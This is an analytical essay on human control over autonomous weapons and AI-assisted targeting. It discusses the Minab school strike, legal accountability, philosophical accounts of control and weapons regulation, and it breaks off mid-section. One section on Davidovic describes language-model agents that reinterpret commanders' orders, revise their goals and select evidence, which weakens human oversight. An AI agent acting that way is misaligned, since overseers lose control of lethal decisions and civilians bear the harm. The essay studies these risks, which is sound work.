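Organizations often respond to an error by adding another approval step. How much this helps depends on whether the people checking can make the same mistake for the same reason.

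Suppose 1,000 entries on a target list are wrong, for example because soldiers have left a building and civilians have moved in. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander each check every entry, and each misses 10 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent, which is one wrong entry in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same outdated list and miss an error only when the list hides it, they all miss the same errors. Together they then miss 10 percent, or 100 entries, and the lawyer and the commander have added nothing.

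Testing the three people separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10 percent in both cases. Most real cases probably lie between the two. Let *s* be the share of errors that nobody can see from the list, and *m* the chance that one person misses any other error. Each person then misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*, which is still 10 percent, and together they miss *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*³. The table shows the number of wrong entries that get through, out of 1,000, and the effect of adding a fourth person who also misses 10 percent.

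| Errors the list hides from everyone | Three checks | A fourth check using the same list | A fourth check using fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

If the list hides even 20 of the 1,000 errors from everyone who uses it, about 21 get through instead of one. A fourth person using the same list would catch almost none of them, but one with fresh images would catch nine in ten, provided the images have no weakness in common with the list. Whoever keeps the list up to date may therefore have more control over the outcome than any of the people who approve targets from it.

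### The strike on the Minab school

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, appears to be a real case of this kind. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists.

The best-supported part concerns the data. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies US forces with military intelligence, still classified it as a military target, Just Security explained. Officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from this old data, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026). According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized, an analyst had flagged the building's new use in 2019, but the people preparing the strike never saw the note because the relevant systems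 did not share data.

Later checks could have caught the mistake only by looking beyond this data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school. But reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison. In a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished, the American commander said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. That may well be true of Minab, but human control would not have prevented the mistake if those humans had the same wrong information.

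Accounts of AI's role conflict. Semafor's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, cites a Bloomberg investigation. In that investigation, officials involved in the unreleased review named overreliance on AI as one factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Their claim is weaker than the newsletter's headline.

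The two accounts may be compatible, because software that speeds up targeting also increases the amount of checking needed. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and 13,000 in the first month. If an analyst needed one hour per target to compare new and old images, checking 1,000 targets in a day would have required 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. But much of that work could have been done over the preceding years, because sites such as naval bases stay in place. The pace of the strikes is therefore a poor excuse for leaving uncorrected an entry that had been wrong since at least 2019.

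A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press, in a report on TribLIVE, that after Hegseth cut their office, staff stopped updating the no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to the mission, but gave no details. Both the former official's account and the claim that officials ignored alerts about old intelligence remain allegations.

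The Department of War (2026) recorded the wider cuts in an annual report, which stated that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two thirds of them. The inspector general found that the Army had also stopped funding a database for reports of civilian harm and the instructors who taught "red teaming", a practice of challenging plans that can catch mistaken targets. Officials had proposed abolishing or shrinking the center in February 2025, and Hegseth had still announced no decision by April 2026. Offices across the department stopped the work anyway, so the program largely ended without anyone formally deciding to end it, which makes it an odd example of the problem of many hands.

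These findings concern the program as a whole and do not establish why the school was on the list. Just Security also reported concerns about the inspector general's political independence, though a politically compliant office would probably not have criticized the administration's cuts. More importantly, the analyst's note went unseen years before the cuts. An official quoted in a CNN report in Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. More staff might have found the mistake, but it is impossible to say how likely that was.

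The Pentagon's handling of the aftermath also has weaknesses. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but CNN reported that by early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the standard intelligence review, which could help show whether other entries on the target lists are equally out of date. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), advisers to Hegseth told staff in October that the report would stay closed until after the November midterms at the earliest. By contrast, Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the 2003 Patriot case the following year.

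### Who answers in law

State responsibility seems best suited to the problem of many hands. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their authority. It is enough to show that an act of the state broke one of its obligations, without identifying which officer or analyst was at fault.

The breach can still be hard to establish. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States could reply that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and that the officers had no reason to doubt theirs. But another part of the government had the 2019 note. If only the officers' knowledge counts, a state could benefit from keeping its databases separate. It seems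 fairer to ask what information a well-run military would have made available to the officers.

Enforcement is a bigger gap, because few courts can hear such a claim against a state without its consent. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

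Under the doctrine of *command responsibility* in the statute of the International Criminal Court, individual military commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine covers a commander who ignores a massacre, but it fits Minab poorly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. It is even harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who knowingly sends an unsuitable weapon into a crowded town may be guilty directly, without this doctrine. The court also has no automatic jurisdiction over a US strike in Iran, because neither country has joined it.

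Armies can discipline people for conduct that isn't criminal. After a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members. It brought no criminal charges because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Developers are even harder to hold liable in court. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging defects in its design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat. Outside combat, American suppliers can still rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), under which a military contractor generally escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,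 the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this defense applies to a general-purpose language model, whose supplier made most of the design choices before the military became a customer.

People injured by civilian products have an easier route to compensation than people injured by weapons. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026 will not have to prove that the developer was careless. International rules are unlikely to close this gap for weapons soon, because the current drafts put few duties on companies.

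### Keeping the organization in the loop

Legal liability comes after the harm and may never reach the person who could have updated the data. Thomas Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer's *Keeping the Organization in the Loop* (2023) argues that keeping individual workers in the loop is not enough to keep an AI system reliable in daily use, because those workers depend on how colleagues, managers and other departments deal with the system.

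They based this on two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software uses data from machines to predict when a part will fail. From these cases they derived four connected loops of activity. A hypothetical factory pump shows how they fit together:

- *Using the AI.* The software warns that the pump will fail, and a technician decides whether to believe it.
- *Doing the original task.* The maintenance crew opens the pump, repairs it if necessary and reports what it found.
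- *Customizing the AI.* Specialists compare such reports with the warnings and adjust the software or its settings.
- *Responding to changes around it.* When the factory starts pumping a thicker liquid, someone tells the specialists that the old definition of "normal" no longer applies.

The practices they found connect these loops. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) develops the approach further with ten patterns for organizing predictive maintenance. Specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows, and refine the rules by which the system improves. This takes time, and Herrmann expects managers will need convincing that it is worth the effort. A company can avoid some of the work by using only AI that has proved highly reliable. If it uses less reliable AI to save time elsewhere, it needs strict human oversight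 and people with enough knowledge and autonomy to compensate for the AI's weaknesses.

Herrmann also warns that management's written rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Groups develop their own conventions about what everybody should do, often through informal conversation. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, the convention was to carry on. Another alert would not necessarily have changed that. It might have taken a superior who delayed strikes because of the alerts and did not punish others for doing the same.

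Two industrial cases cannot show that these practices would prevent wrongful strikes, and factories can discover their errors more easily than armies can. A maintenance crew that opens a pump after a warning and finds nothing wrong knows the same day that the warning was false. When a missile destroys the wrong building, the people who maintain the target list may learn of it only if someone investigates and sends them the result.

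## When an earlier decision counts as control

The programmers who wrote Patriot's missile criteria influenced what happened to the Tornado but did not control it. A sniper who pulls the trigger clearly controls the shot. Many disputed decisions fall between these two cases, such as a commander's order to release a munition that will find its own target an hour later. Whether that order counts as control depends on what control requires beyond influence.

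### Tracking and tracing

People hold one another responsible for things they could no longer prevent at the time. A driver may be too drunk to avoid an accident, but people still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain how control over a machine can begin long before the machine acts.

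They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a person outside needs rescuing fails the first test. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt the two tests into two conditions for meaningful human control:

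- *Tracking.* The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. Suppose a commander does not want to attack a building if children are inside. A weapon that destroys an empty building tracks this reason only if it would have held its fire had children been there. Software can seem to pass such a test by luck. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

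*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on the machine's behavior varying with the controller's reasons than on a direct causal link between the two. Earlier decisions can therefore count. The relevant reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's, and the "system" includes the people and surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists can still meet the tracking condition if engineers give it a separate lane. By the same logic, a weapon that cannot recognize civilians could meet it in a place that civilians cannot reach.

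Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject some critics' demand that a person decide on each autonomous weapon attack shortly before it happens. They agree with Roorda that distance in space and time does not by itself end control. But they think he is too confident that current military procedures will preserve it, because an official duty to understand the weapon and the conditions of its use does not guarantee that anyone does. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it quickly.

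Strange as it may seem, their account also implies that a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, meets both conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly answerable for it. Control in this sense is necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

Tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favor one action over all others. Judging whether harm to civilians would be excessive looks like such a case, since two careful commanders can agree on the facts and still disagree about the attack. If a weapon is to act on that judgment without them, someone has to choose one answer in advance and be prepared to defend it.

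### The thermostat

Wood thinks that tracking demands too much. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F, and it then heats and cools the room without him. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but in Wood's view he still controls the temperature.

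Wood also considers a smarter thermostat, since one could object that an ordinary one is too simple to compare with an autonomous system. The new thermostat uses sensors and machine learning to estimate how warm he feels, and adjusts the room until it feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. He could have changed the setting early that morning, but he forgot. According to Wood, the thermostat was still under his control, and he was at fault for neglecting his duty to his colleague.

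Wood applies the same reasoning to an anti-tank weapon that recognizes its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it at night when farmers are not working, or require more of its sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control requires people only in the policy loop. If the order is to destroy every armored vehicle in one grid square, the weapon's attacks there carry out what its user wanted.

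The weapon might still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares its user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from. The soldier knows civilians might be inside, and he cannot choose where the fragments go, but nobody would say he has no control over the grenade.

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if its users know it well enough to foresee what it will do and narrow the possible outcomes. A system is *will-offloading* if its users let it decide for them. His main example is software that recommends targets. An officer who sees the recommendation before forming an opinion, and trusts the software more than his own judgment, may approve strike after strike without deciding anything. Not all such software has this effect, and design and training can reduce it. But if Wood is right, an army may have more control over a weapon that nobody can stop than over strikes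 that an officer approves one by one.

This is the strongest part of Wood's case, because it explains why a person's presence is a poor measure of control. His case is weaker where he requires very little for control. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it with criminal negligence. A person can have that kind of control and almost no say in who gets hit. Wood accepts this because he thinks people can control only the processes they set in motion, never fully the outcomes. But those who demand human control over weapons mostly care about the outcomes. His view protects civilians only if other rules, such as the duties to distinguish and to take precautions, provide the protection that critics expect from a requirement of human control.

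Wood also assumes that developers, states and commanders are trying in good faith to obey the law, because no rule would restrain people who ignore rules. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a definition of control to stop war criminals. But a well-meaning commander may still overestimate a weapon, and many law-abiding people are in a hurry, like the officials who reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Rules can influence such people, so it matters whether the rules require only care or also require somebody to check.

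### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the Dutch government's "wider loop" is overly permissive. Control at the planning stage may be enough for targets that planners already know about and have mapped, but it helps much less with targets that turn up later. The state still owes civilians a duty of care after it releases a weapon, and nobody can fulfill that duty if the weapon then acts alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a similar objection. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also by Amoroso and Tamburrini, quotes its statement that control in the wider loop does "not adequately capture" what humanitarian law requires.

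Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do three things they think a plan alone cannot do: stop a weapon that is about to make a disastrous mistake, be answerable under criminal law for what it does, and make the moral decision to take a life. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, so they match different uses to five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

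| Level | What the person does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Watches and can abort | Defense against objects such as incoming missiles |
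| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand and then does nothing more | Only within extremely tight limits of space and time |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception to the first two levels. An exception would be a rule such as "if the weapon only defends against objects, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it".

Wood objects that requiring direct control over each attack is a disguised ban, because it would outlaw missile defenses that armies have used for decades. The table largely avoids this problem by allowing such defenses at level 4, but not completely, because according to Wood some of them often operate without anyone in or on the loop.

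At level 5, Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for a salvo of missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile selects its own target, but a person has already identified the particular line of tanks they are ordered to destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, so they too accept that an earlier decision can be enough, provided that it settles precisely what the weapons will hit.

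Amoroso and Tamburrini are much stricter about how precise the earlier decision has to be. The British Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. It cannot loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that the box contains valid targets, or the missile will be wasted. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini find a link missing between the operator's decision and the target. They call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. An early version of Brimstone, which could only operate autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets with a laser.

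### How quickly a decision goes out of date

Facts can change between a decision and an attack. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes that commanders control an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the difficulty is in the word "similar". A commander needs good reason to believe that the real situation matches the one he had in mind, and that belief is harder to justify when the surroundings are confusing or change quickly. A newer version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars, and in that time an enemy could move a radar next to a school.

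Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. As the distance and delay grow, a user has to take more precautions, but he sees no point at which delay in itself ends control. He is right that there is no sharp boundary. The size of the problem, however, varies enormously. Suppose that changes which would make an attack wrong occur at random in some area, on average once every ten hours. The chance of at least one such change within *t* hours is

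1 − e^(−*t*/10).

| Time from decision to impact | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 1 in 36,000 |
| 2 minutes | about 1 in 300 |
| 1 hour | about 1 in 10 |
| 9 hours | about 6 in 10 |

In an empty desert, such changes might happen once a year. The chance over nine hours would then be about 1 in 1,000, less than the chance over two minutes in the busier place. Wood's reply is therefore much more convincing for a desert than for a town.

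If someone checks the area after eight hours and can call the weapon back, only changes after that check pose a risk. Level 3 works this way for planned attacks, because the person who approves the target only has to confirm that nothing important has changed since the planning.

The formula assumes a constant rate of change. This is optimistic in a war, because fighting can raise the rate sharply just when commanders most want to use the weapon.

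### Doubts about moral control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that weapons shape what their users notice, consider possible and think is justified. She therefore rejects the picture of a weapon as a neutral tool that a clear-headed user directs. Her paper *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes three kinds of limits on people who work with AI-enabled weapons. They tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores doubts and missing evidence. They often cannot find out what a system's output is based on, and frequent software updates may prevent them from forming a reliable idea of how it behaves. The system may also be too fast for them. Schwarz writes that she is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control for a morally meaningful decision.

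Much of Schwarz's argument concerns people who respond to a machine's suggestions during an operation. One example is ATLAS, a US Army project to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster. A planner who sets a weapon's limits the day before has time to think and ask for advice, so speed is hardly a problem. To this extent her argument even helps Wood, whose complaint about will-offloading software is much like hers.

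Schwarz's other points apply to planners too. They may understand the software no better than a tank crew does, and their plan may rest on a machine's recommendations. Schwarz also thinks that moral agency includes the capacity to feel pity and spare someone the rules would allow a soldier to kill. A planner cannot do this for people he never sees. Wood could answer that artillery crews do not see their targets either. That is true, and it suggests that soldiers began losing the chance to show such mercy long before autonomous weapons, but the loss may still matter.

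Schwarz offers a theoretical argument supported by research on automation bias, and does not measure how often users of particular weapons defer to them. The argument gives good reason to distrust a claim of control that rests only on someone's authority to decide, but it leaves open the possibility that, with enough training, enough time or a simple enough weapon, that person could be in control.

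### When everyone has a share and nobody has control

Schwarz adds that taking responsibility becomes harder when a decision is spread over many people and devices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen without bad intentions. The programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. Some people in the organization have the necessary knowledge and others are willing to answer for the result, but no single person has both, so the tracing condition fails.

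A diagram of such a project could look reassuring because it shows human decisions at every stage, even though nobody on the project would stop a bad mission. The problem of many hands is mostly about whom to blame afterwards, but here control is missing before anything goes wrong.

It would be unreasonable to expect one person to know everything. Airline pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and in an emergency they may have a split second to follow a collision-avoidance system. Van den Hoven argues that before a flight, pilots must check, or have others check, whether the aircraft will allow them to do what they ought to do. If they have done so and someone else made a mistake earlier, responsibility shifts to that person. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

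Ekelhof's distributed control can meet this standard, but distribution alone isn't enough. In her F-16 example, at least one person would have to know both how the bombs might miss and that they would be held responsible for the strike. Even a list that names an owner for every decision can fail the standard if the owners of the alarm threshold and the mission never talk to each other.

### Agents that reinterpret their orders

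The case for earlier control depends on the assumption that what people decide beforehand stays fixed. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that this assumption fails for agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses sensors or other software to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. She is mainly concerned with agents used to combine and analyze intelligence before anyone chooses a target.

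In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) identifies four features that make these agents useful but also weaken human judgment. The first is *initiative*, which lets an agent decide which sensor to consult, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. Developers can write a rule about when it must ask, but a language model may then interpret that rule. The second feature, *interpretation*, also lets the agent make sense of conflicting reports, such as one that shows four vehicles and another that mentions a small convoy. Because the agent is *goal-oriented*, it translates a commander's intent into smaller goals and reorders them as things change. Its *dynamic memory* may lead it to respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, because something it recorded hours earlier has changed its assessment. The observer may not be able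 to tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

Davidovic proposes a minimum standard for human control: human judgment must be one of the main explanations for an outcome. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charges, but the man was charged mainly because the police officer withheld the video. In a summary of her paper, Davidovic writes that "the button-press is not where the decision was made" if an agent has selected the evidence.

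Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step. But she thinks the judgment of developers and testers no longer explains the outcome when it is too far removed from it, as it is with an agent that keeps revising its goals and context. She does not say exactly where the limit lies, which she calls one of the most important questions in the debate.

Her argument is conceptual, and she says it is unclear how far armies have gone with such agents. It also seems a little too broad. A general's staff likewise interprets orders, sets smaller goals and remembers what happened last week, yet the general's intent still helps explain what the staff does. The more important difference is that a general can question staff officers, who understand their orders and can answer for them. When an agent takes over their work, there may be nobody left who meets the tracing condition.

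Some earlier decisions would still hold. Davidovic recommends building in elements that no language model interprets. If ordinary code blocks a third attack, the limit holds whatever the agent concludes. An instruction to "attack only supply trucks" does not hold in the same way, because the agent has to interpret it. Wood might agree with much of this, since he excludes weapons that learn in the field. An agent that stores memories during a mission comes close to being such a weapon, even if the underlying model stays the same.

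### A munition over a road

An invented case shows where the accounts differ. At two in the afternoon, an army releases a munition over a four-kilometer stretch of road. It will circle for up to three hours and attack the first truck that matches the enemy's supply trucks. Scouts have watched the road for a week and seen only military traffic. The commander knows that the munition recognizes trucks but not the people in them, and that nobody can recall it. At three, shelling drives people out of a nearby town and onto the road, some of them in old army trucks. Twenty minutes later, the munition destroys one of these trucks with two families inside.

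In Wood's view, the munition was under meaningful human control because the commander chose the target type, the place and the time, understood the weapon and knew that something could go wrong. The remaining question is whether he took enough precautions. With a town so close to the fighting, three hours with no way to recall the munition may well have been negligent, but on this view the commander still exercised control.

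The case meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because the commander understood the weapon and knew that he would have to answer for it. It probably fails their tracking condition, because he had a strong reason not to attack a truck full of families, and neither the munition nor anything around it could respond to that reason. This was already true at two o'clock, when the road was empty. One could argue that a week of observation made civilians unlikely enough, since the condition does not demand perfect reliability, but that is hard to accept so close to a town under threat. The conditions also imply, uncomfortably, that the commander would have been in control if he had wanted to kill refugees, because the munition would have tracked his reasons.

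Amoroso and Tamburrini would have objected to using the munition even before the refugees arrived, because it searches for occupied vehicles at level 5 for far longer than their exception allows. They would still have objected if it had destroyed a real supply truck, because no person chose that truck.

Schwarz would probably doubt that adding a person solves the problem. An operator who sees a truck labeled as a match on a screen and has a few seconds to respond might approve the attack too. She would also worry about the planning, where having such a munition available made it seem reasonable to leave a road under threat for three hours.

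Davidovic's minimum standard might be met, because anyone explaining why the truck was hit would soon mention the commander's order to attack trucks on that road until five o'clock. The explanation would change if he had only told an agent to disrupt the enemy's supplies, and the agent had chosen the road, the hours and the description of the target. His order would then explain why an attack happened, but not why it happened on that road.

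Now suppose the army had kept a drone over the road and could recall the munition. The drone's crew notice the refugees at five past three and recall the munition by ten past. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the munition, drone and crew together now respond to the commander's reason, so tracking succeeds. For Wood, the commander has more control than before, though he already had enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still not allow this use, because they allow level 4 only for defense against objects and would want a person to approve each truck as a target here. Limiting the munition's flight to half an hour would also have saved the refugees, without a drone or crew.

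### Conditions for earlier control

Taken together, the arguments support treating an earlier decision as control over a system's effects when it meets four conditions:

- *Foreseeable effects.* The person who releases the system knows from tests in similar conditions what it will do and what it cannot distinguish, and the system does not revise its goals afterwards.
- *Tight bounds.* The area and duration are small enough, given how fast the place changes, that the facts behind the decision will very probably still hold at the last possible attack. Hardware or ordinary code enforces these bounds.
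- *A way to revoke the decision.* Someone is watching and can call the system off in time. If the attack follows within seconds or a few minutes, the short delay can take the place of this condition.
- *An identifiable decision-maker.* One person understands the system's limits, knows that he or she will answer for the result, and has the power to refuse.

The commander in the first version of the road case met the last condition and perhaps the first, but not the other two.

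Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept these conditions, since they make tracking and tracing likely. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider them insufficient for most attacks, unless the bounds were so tight that a person had in effect chosen the target. Roff and Moyes would add that a person must make a new legal judgment before each attack. Schwarz would doubt that the decision-maker's understanding is ever as good as the fourth condition requires. Davidovic could accept the conditions for simpler weapons but would not expect agents built on language models to meet the first.

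Wood would raise the opposite objection. He does not think that control requires a way to revoke a decision, and he would treat the tightness of the bounds as a question of whether the attack was permissible. This disagreement has little practical effect for a weapon that hits its target within a minute, but it determines whether an army may launch one that circles for nine hours.

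## What changes in the rules for weapons

A rule that "a human must be in the loop" places a duty on one person, the operator. The four conditions for earlier control also involve lawyers, testers, engineers and commanders. A rule based on these conditions has to give each of these people a specific task and give someone else a way to check that they did it. Some existing rules do this, and the CCW expert group tried to write more between 2024 and 2026.

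### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention operators. The duty falls on the state and applies long before anyone fires the weapon.

With most weapons, the lawyers' task is fairly simple. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A rifle passes easily, since the soldier decides whom to shoot. With the launcher-hunting drone, part of that decision is already in the software, so the lawyers also need to know how well it distinguishes launchers from trucks, and in what conditions. The drone may be lawful to use over an empty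 desert but not over a busy road. The most useful result of such a review is a list of conditions for lawful use, provided somebody gives it to the commander. Mexico's delegate made a similar point in the expert group's final week of talks, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The article has obvious gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the reviews, and the state need not publish the results. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

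Article 36 is also hard to apply to software updates, because it covers "new" weapons but does not define how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. A supplier may retrain the drone's software every month, and the lawyers who approved the first version will not have examined the second. But retesting every update could take many trials. If an army installed an update every week and repeated 300 trials for each, it would need 15,600 trials a year.

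Drafters have therefore looked for a threshold for review. Under the expert group's draft of December 2025, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain preferred the word "material", which is more familiar to the lawyers who carry out reviews.

All thresholds of this kind are flawed because nobody knows how much a retrained model has changed until somebody tests it. A rule that named kinds of change would be easier to apply. For example, it could require new tests after any retraining of the part that recognizes targets, and another legal review if the results fell outside the range the lawyers had approved.

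### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

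Most of the directive concerns what people do before a weapon is in use. Under the 2023 version:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
- Designers must make it complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it.

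The last duty is much easier to check than a loop position, because the officials either signed or did not, and everyone knows which offices they hold. A signature does not show how carefully they read the file.

The exemptions are wide. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need senior approval, so a system like Patriot probably wouldn't need it, though it would still have to be tested. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is department policy rather than law, the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

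### From guiding principles to a draft

The CCW expert group started with eleven much vaguer guiding principles, agreed in 2019, several of which cover the lifecycle. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle". Interaction between humans and machines may take different forms at different stages. Risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Principle (e) repeats the duty of legal review.

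Most of these principles do not specify who must do what, so hardly anyone could be shown to have broken them. The group's 2023 report was somewhat more concrete. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, train operators adequately, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with the law.

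From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, and in it "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision on legal review, had called such phrases an "overarching shorthand". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 argued that these phrases have substance only through specific obligations to control the context and understand the weapon, and that the rolling text was supplying those obligations.

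The December draft presented its rules in three parts. The first set limits on use, and would have banned the use of any weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Under it, states should also restrict target types, duration, area and number of engagements. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and ensure that someone can deactivate it or that it disables itself.

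The second part covered the lifecycle of a weapon. States should review new weapons and significant modifications, test weapons with realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and reduce data bias and automation bias. The third part covered accountability. States must hold individuals accountable through a responsible chain of command and have internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations of the law. They should also provide interfaces that people can understand.

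Set against the four conditions for earlier control, the draft did fairly well:

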